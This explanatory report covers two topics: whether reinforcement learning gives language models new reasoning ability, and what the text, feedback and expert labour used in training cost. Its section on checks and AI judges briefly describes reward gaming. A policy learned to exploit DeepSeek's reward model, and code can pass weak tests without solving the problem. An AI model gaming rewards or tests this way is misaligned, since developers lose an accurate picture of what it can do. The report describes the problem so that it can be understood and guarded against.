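R1-Zero became far more likely to solve a competition problem at the first attempt. It may still have been able to solve the same problems before, if only once in a hundred attempts. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts each. If a model has probability p of solving a problem at each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

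pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In this invented example, reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving problem A from 2% to 60% but lowers its chance of solving problem B from 1% to zero.

| Problem | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 30% | 96% | 50% |

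In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in maths, coding and problems that include images. Trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. In one training run, accuracy at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell.

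A model with 256 attempts might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest school maths problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems. It also gave high probability to solutions the trained model had written, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, in contrast, increased the number of problems the student could solve.

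#### Replies from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in their paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 has fallen. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and cause it to fail on other problems it could previously solve.

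They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems to see how this happens. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the problems, first-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it became unable to solve a larger number of others.

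A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 about 60% of the time. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These failures would provide no training signal under GRPO, so the training presumably worked by making the wrong answers less likely.

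The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint improved results with both 1 and 32 attempts. When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved only its reliability. The paper suggests that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, leaving it less to discover. This cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because their maths models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

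Studies of what changes inside the model disagree as well. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school maths. Probes were about equally good at detecting arithmetic mistakes in the model's reasoning at every stage, which suggests that its internal representation of these mistakes had not improved. Accuracy at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that test used only 128 problems, so the gain amounts to about three problems.

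*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. These features may have formed during training, or the model may have started using existing ones for reasoning.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build a new ability by getting better at smaller tasks it can already do. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model can already do every step, but in practice it can't solve the whole problem, because it would succeed only about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it would solve the whole problem about once in eight attempts.

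The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a family of these methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It also warns about contamination, where test problems appear in the training data. Reinforcement learning on a contaminated model may appear to improve its reasoning when it only improves its recall of answers.

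The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and can extend them when the training problems are hard enough. Yue, Chen and Bangera's experiments used models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. But automatic checks work best after pretraining has given the model some chance of solving the problems.

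### Transfer to new rules

Even if reinforcement learning adds little new ability, it may teach skills that transfer better than those learned from demonstrations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task that uses images. When the rules or the images changed, models trained with reinforcement learning performed better, while those fine-tuned on demonstrations tended to repeat what they had memorised. This may be because a reward lets the model find any approach that works, instead of teaching it one particular response as a demonstration does.

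However, the models still needed fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because otherwise their output was too irregular to train on. Better demonstrations can also reduce the difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to improve generalisation, and cites evidence that small models can learn to reason better through distillation than through reinforcement learning.

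### What checks and judges miss

An automatic check tests only what its designer chose to measure. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. Similarly, a program can pass a weak set of tests without solving the problem.

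Judging each reasoning step can catch some of these errors. Yang and colleagues describe reward models trained on human labels for each step. To avoid this labelling work, developers can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. These counts can mislead because a model may recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. The survey cites evidence that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones, and that combining the two gives better labels.

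Where no exact check exists, an AI judge has many of the same problems as human approval. It may prefer answers in its own style, and a policy trained on its scores would then learn that style whether or not readers like it. DeepSeek's judge compared each pair of responses four times in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the better and worse responses similar in length overall. Even so, they used the resulting reward model for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training, because longer use led the policy to exploit it.

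Guo and colleagues still consider tasks that lack a reliable reward, such as writing, an open problem. For these tasks, they used human-made demonstrations and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Rubrics

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. A model checks the response against each one, and a simple version of the reward is:

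reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a user wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. A rubric might give 4 points for inventing no legal rights, 3 for asking for a repair by a specific date, 2 for saying when the boiler failed and 1 for a polite tone. A letter that meets every criterion except the repair date would earn 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. GRPO can use such scores to compare eight letters, just as it compares right and wrong answers.

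The principles in Constitutional AI apply to every harmful prompt, but a rubric can be specific to one request. A judge will also find it easier to check whether a letter contains a date than to decide how good the letter is. Somebody still has to use judgement to choose the criteria and weights. If the rubric doesn't mention length, a five-page letter can get full marks.

The model that applies the rubric can make mistakes too, as GPT-5-mini did when it graded essays. Yang and colleagues describe an approach that automates more of the process by extracting rules from one model and using another to check whether responses follow them. People would then need to check that the rules are worth following.

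### What people still write

DeepSeek used 26,000 maths problems from exams and competitions and 17,000 programming contest problems for reinforcement learning. People had written these for students and contestants, so DeepSeek could reuse the problems and most of the answers, much as it reused existing text for pretraining. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone must first make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

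The programming sites had not published their original tests, so DeepSeek used a model to write programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek then ran past submissions from the sites on these tests. A test was invalid if correct submissions failed it, and the most useful tests caught incorrect submissions. The process was largely automatic, but it depended on thousands of correct and incorrect solutions that contestants had already written.

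DeepSeek gave its AI judge detailed written instructions to answer the question itself first, compare both responses with its own answer and correct any mistakes it found. The judge then had to consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise. Editing such instructions can change thousands of labels at once, so a small mistake in them can do much more damage than one careless annotator.

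As a model improves, it also needs harder problems, because it learns little from those it always solves. Exams and contests contain a limited number of hard problems, so developers may eventually have to pay experts to write more.

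## Who pays for the text and the feedback, and how much?

AI companies get most of their pretraining text for free, although people spent billions of hours writing it. For the later stages they buy demonstrations, judgements and problems, usually through agencies. The people who produce these earn between a few dollars a day and $400 an hour.

### What the text would cost to write

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Most companies publish only the size of their training data, so Kandpal and Raffel ignored quality and counted words. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

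For 15 trillion tokens, at 0.75 words per token, their method gives:

- 15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion ÷ 30 = 375 billion minutes, or 6.25 billion hours
- 6.25 billion × $3.85 = about $24 billion

About three million people would have to type full-time for a year.

For every model, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training, which included hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, but the figure for DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind R1, was about 6,000. For GPT-4, it was about 300. The ratio depends on the price of computing as well as the amount of text, so halving the training cost would double the ratio even if the text stayed the same.

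Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. At 30 words a minute, an author would finish a 70,000-word novel in 39 hours and earn $150. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or about 80 cents a word. At that rate, 11.25 trillion words would cost $9 trillion. Most web pages took far less work than an encyclopaedia, so a realistic figure is probably between $24 billion and $9 trillion.

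#### Whether companies owe this money

Replacement cost measures how much work went into the text. It would be a fair price if a developer had commissioned the text, but most of the writers were writing for other readers, and many had already received a salary, a fee or some other benefit. Training on a page also doesn't use it up, so if ten companies trained on the same blog post and each paid its replacement cost, they would pay for the same hour of writing ten times.

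A developer who had to pay by the word would also buy less text. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training on the same text four times did little harm to quality. Buying a quarter of the text and training on it four times would cut the $24 billion to about $6 billion. They suggest that researchers look for the best way to divide a fixed budget between text and computing, as the Chinchilla study did for parameters and tokens.

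Some people compare training to ordinary learning. An engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language and later gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share of it. However, a chatbot that answers the same question for millions of people might take away the blogger's readers, which one engineer is unlikely to do. This is a reason to compensate writers for lost income, which could be much more or much less than the cost of writing the text again.

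Paying everyone would also be difficult. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten companies. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight companies and more than 100% for three. Compulsory payment in advance could therefore leave only the richest companies able to train large models. Royalties would spread the cost over time, but few web pages identify their author in a form that software can read. Most writers would receive little either way. At the assumed rates, a blogger with 100 posts of 2,000 words each would get about $430.

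### What companies pay for text

AI companies pay some publishers and websites. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements with The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley, Vox Media, Reddit and Shutterstock. Many of these agreements have no published price, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The money goes to whoever owns the text or controls access to it, so Reddit gets the fee for posts its users wrote.

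The largest payment so far is a legal settlement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). It covers roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,000 each before legal fees. That is about 20 times the $150 that Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for a novel.

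The settlement does not set a price for training on books, because the claims concerned the pirated copies. In the United States, whether a company may train on a book it obtained lawfully depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. AI companies argue that training qualifies because it turns the text into something new.

Courts have not settled whether AI companies may copy protected text for training without permission. The Rio Times reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were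 still pending in November.

A developer can avoid much of the uncertainty by using text whose authors have given permission for reuse or whose copyright has expired. Several public collections of such text contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. They have fewer recent news stories and conversations than the open web, so a model trained only on them may learn less about some subjects.

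### Whether text is running out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that developers would be training on nearly all suitable public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the supply at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, but thought it could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

By December 2025, the leading companies had already used up the text that was easy to get, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025). Kandpal and Raffel wrote the same year that training datasets were still a small fraction of the text on the web. Both may be right, because the filtering for Olmo 3 showed that much of the web is of little use for training. More websites also now use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' software to stay away, although there is evidence that companies often ignore these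 requests.

A rough calculation suggests that the largest training runs still use much less than 300 trillion tokens. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, a run of that size would use:

- 18 trillion tokens, at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter
- 53 trillion tokens, at Olmo 3's 170 tokens per parameter

Nor has any shortage stopped pretraining from improving, as the recent fall in OpenAI's loss shows.

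#### Text written by models

Developers can add to the supply with synthetic text, as they did for Olmo 3's midtraining. Synthetic text is most useful when software can check it, as with solutions to maths problems.

On subjects without such checks, synthetic text can lose rare information. Suppose one web page in 10,000 mentions a certain village, and a model that mentions the village equally often writes 10,000 new pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them will mention it, in which case a second model trained only on those pages could not learn that the village exists. Developers can prevent this by adding the synthetic pages to the original ones instead of replacing them.

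The main cost of synthetic text, which is written by a model, is computing. The people whose writing was used to train that model usually get no payment when developers train another model on its output.

### Spending on human data in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has good statistics on what AI companies spend on human work for post-training. The Verge gives a rough figure of over $10 billion for 2025, based on estimates from investors and people in the industry, and attributes the vast majority of it to about five companies. Perrigo's *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Time, 2025) reports a forecast from industry insiders, who think the market for expert data could eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

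The suppliers' sales are consistent with spending in the billions:

- Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.
- Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024.
- Mercor's sales reached a rate of $500 million a year in September 2025.
- Handshake's AI training business reached $150 million a year in November 2025. It has since grown to nearly $1 billion, as Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

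Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because suppliers also buy from each other. In early 2024, for example, Scale AI asked Mercor to find it 1,200 software engineers. The figures also include the share that suppliers keep, so Mercor's payments to its contractors are a better guide to what workers receive. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $1.5 billion a year. That is about $133 a day each.

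Daniel Kang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that companies now spend more on human data for post-training than on the computing to train their models. This would be a big change since InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors did the labelling. The estimate leaves out the computing used to run finished models, and it is uncertain because the companies publish neither figure.

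If $10 billion went entirely to workers at $50 an hour, it would pay for 200 million hours, about 3% of the 6.25 billion hours it took to write the pretraining text in Kandpal and Raffel's calculation. Companies are therefore spending heavily on a relatively small amount of skilled work, while they get most of the pretraining text for free.

Labelling companies can also lose value quickly. The Australian company Appen was worth the equivalent of $4.3 billion in August 2020 and less than $130 million by late 2025. Five customers had provided 80% of its revenue.

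### From crowd workers to professionals

In the early 2010s, workers on Mechanical Turk earned pennies for labelling pictures of cats and dogs. Training chatbots required people who could compare whole answers, and Surge paid them around $30 an hour. As the answers improved, fewer people could tell which was better. For example, judging medical advice requires medical training.

By August 2024, companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data. William Falcon, the head of an AI software company, told Fortune (2024) that this was "a crazy use of legal hours" but that anything high-stakes needed an expert. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers.

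Few jobs pay that much. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the platforms that recruit these workers. The table compares the median rates at the highest- and lowest-paying platforms on 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest-paying platform, per hour | Lowest-paying platform, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
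| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Part of the gap is because the platforms hire in different countries. But large differences remain among jobs open to people in the United States, where the typical rate for law, medicine and finance combined was $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another. These are advertised rates from AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, and people can earn much less per hour once they count unpaid time.

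Four journalists described their AI training work to the Reuters Institute at Oxford in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Two of them, employed at Meta and xAI, earned more than they had in journalism. The other two usually earned less. One was paid by the task to label data, and the other worked by the hour for a German start-up, writing rules to turn press releases into news stories.

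### The price of a task with a check

Creating a task and deciding what counts as success can take much longer than comparing two answers.

People who write rubrics say that one often takes ten hours or more. At $100 an hour, that is at least $1,000. The Verge's sources in the data industry say that companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At $1,000 each, 100,000 rubrics would cost $100 million. Developers can reuse a rubric to score any number of responses, so each score costs far less than the rubric itself.

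The work takes so long because the criteria have to be very specific. In a medical test OpenAI published, one question is about an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. That question has 16 more criteria, and the whole test has nearly 50,000.

To learn tasks that involve using a computer, a model also needs somewhere to practise. Developers buy environments, which are simplified copies of shopping, delivery or office software where the model can click and type until it completes the task. The Verge reports that this market is booming, but companies keep the details of their training secret and prices are hard to find. An environment may cost far more than a rubric, because it needs programmers to build it as well as experts to write the tasks and checks.

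Maths problems with a checkable answer look cheaper. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertises $50 an hour for writing them. However, half of the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's problems, which pay $25 an hour, and writers get nothing for problems that the model solves quickly. Someone who spent 20 hours reviewing and 20 hours writing, but got nothing for 5 of the writing hours because the model solved those problems quickly, would earn $1,250, or about $31 an hour.

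Under this payment rule, the developer gets the hard problems it needs, but writers are not paid for failed attempts, and this unpaid work increases as models improve.

### Working conditions

Even well-paid work is often insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms that treat professionals earning $150 an hour or more as expendable. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in Longreads that she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

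A job advertisement does not always lead to paid work. The Pulitzer Center (2025) found that one platform, Mindrift, advertised over 5,770 jobs in about four months. Many people who signed up waited weeks or months without getting any tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with workers at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, and at its competitors. Outlier mostly did not pay workers for training and meetings. Scale AI and Surge both face lawsuits in California over unpaid wages.

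Workers also worry about what they are helping to build. In a survey of US data workers by the CWA, a trade union, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. The union concludes that these workers' conditions resemble those of data workers in poorer countries. A union has an interest in drawing attention to bad conditions, but the interviews and the count of Mindrift's advertisements point to similar problems.

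#### Low-paid labelling

In July 2025, Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks to AI developers, argued in an essay that low-paid data work was over because training models now required experts. Perrigo agrees that most of the new money goes to experts, but reports that low-paid work has kept growing in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Perrigo that the number of such workers was not falling. Many have moved from moderating content to labelling data, and then to checking the output of AI models.

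Some data workers earn A$6 a day or less, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. They have no formal contracts, and the platforms class them as "users". Workers often don't know which company will use their labels, and they have few ways to appeal if a platform rejects their work.

Content moderators remove violent or abusive posts from websites, and companies can use their decisions to train software to do the same. Perrigo found that some of Meta's contractors in Kenya earned as little as $1.50 an hour for this work. OpenAI used workers from the same outsourcing company to make ChatGPT less toxic. In both cases, workers said they had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder because of the job. Despite such software, Meta and TikTok still use thousands of contractors to remove harmful content.

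### Who makes and who gets paid for each stage's data

The amounts in this table come from Olmo 3, InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and the reports above. They show the scale of each kind of work, since no single developer has published a full set of prices.

| Stage | Who makes the data | Amount | Unit price | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People writing for other readers | 5.5 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | Nothing for most web pages; about $3,000 a book in Anthropic's settlement | Mostly nobody; some publishers, websites and authors |
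| Midtraining | Original writers and other models | 100 billion tokens, run twice (Olmo 3) | Mainly computing for the synthetic part | Mostly computing suppliers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Contractors or other models | 13,000 prompts (InstructGPT) to 2.25 million examples (Olmo 3) | Typical advertised rates of $18 to $180 an hour for professional work | Contractors and agencies, or computing suppliers |
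| Comparisons | Contractors or other models | About 33,000 ranked prompts (InstructGPT) | $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label in 2023 | Contractors and agencies, or model providers |
| Problems with automatic checks | Exam and contest authors, or contractors | 26,000 maths problems (DeepSeek-R1) | Advertised at $50 an hour for new problems | Contractors and agencies; often nobody for reused problems |
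| Rubrics | Professionals | Tens to hundreds of thousands per training run | About $1,000 each, at ten hours and $100 an hour | Professionals and agencies |
| Labelling harmful content | Moderators and low-paid data workers | Not published | As little as $1.50 an hour for moderation in Kenya | Workers and outsourcing companies |
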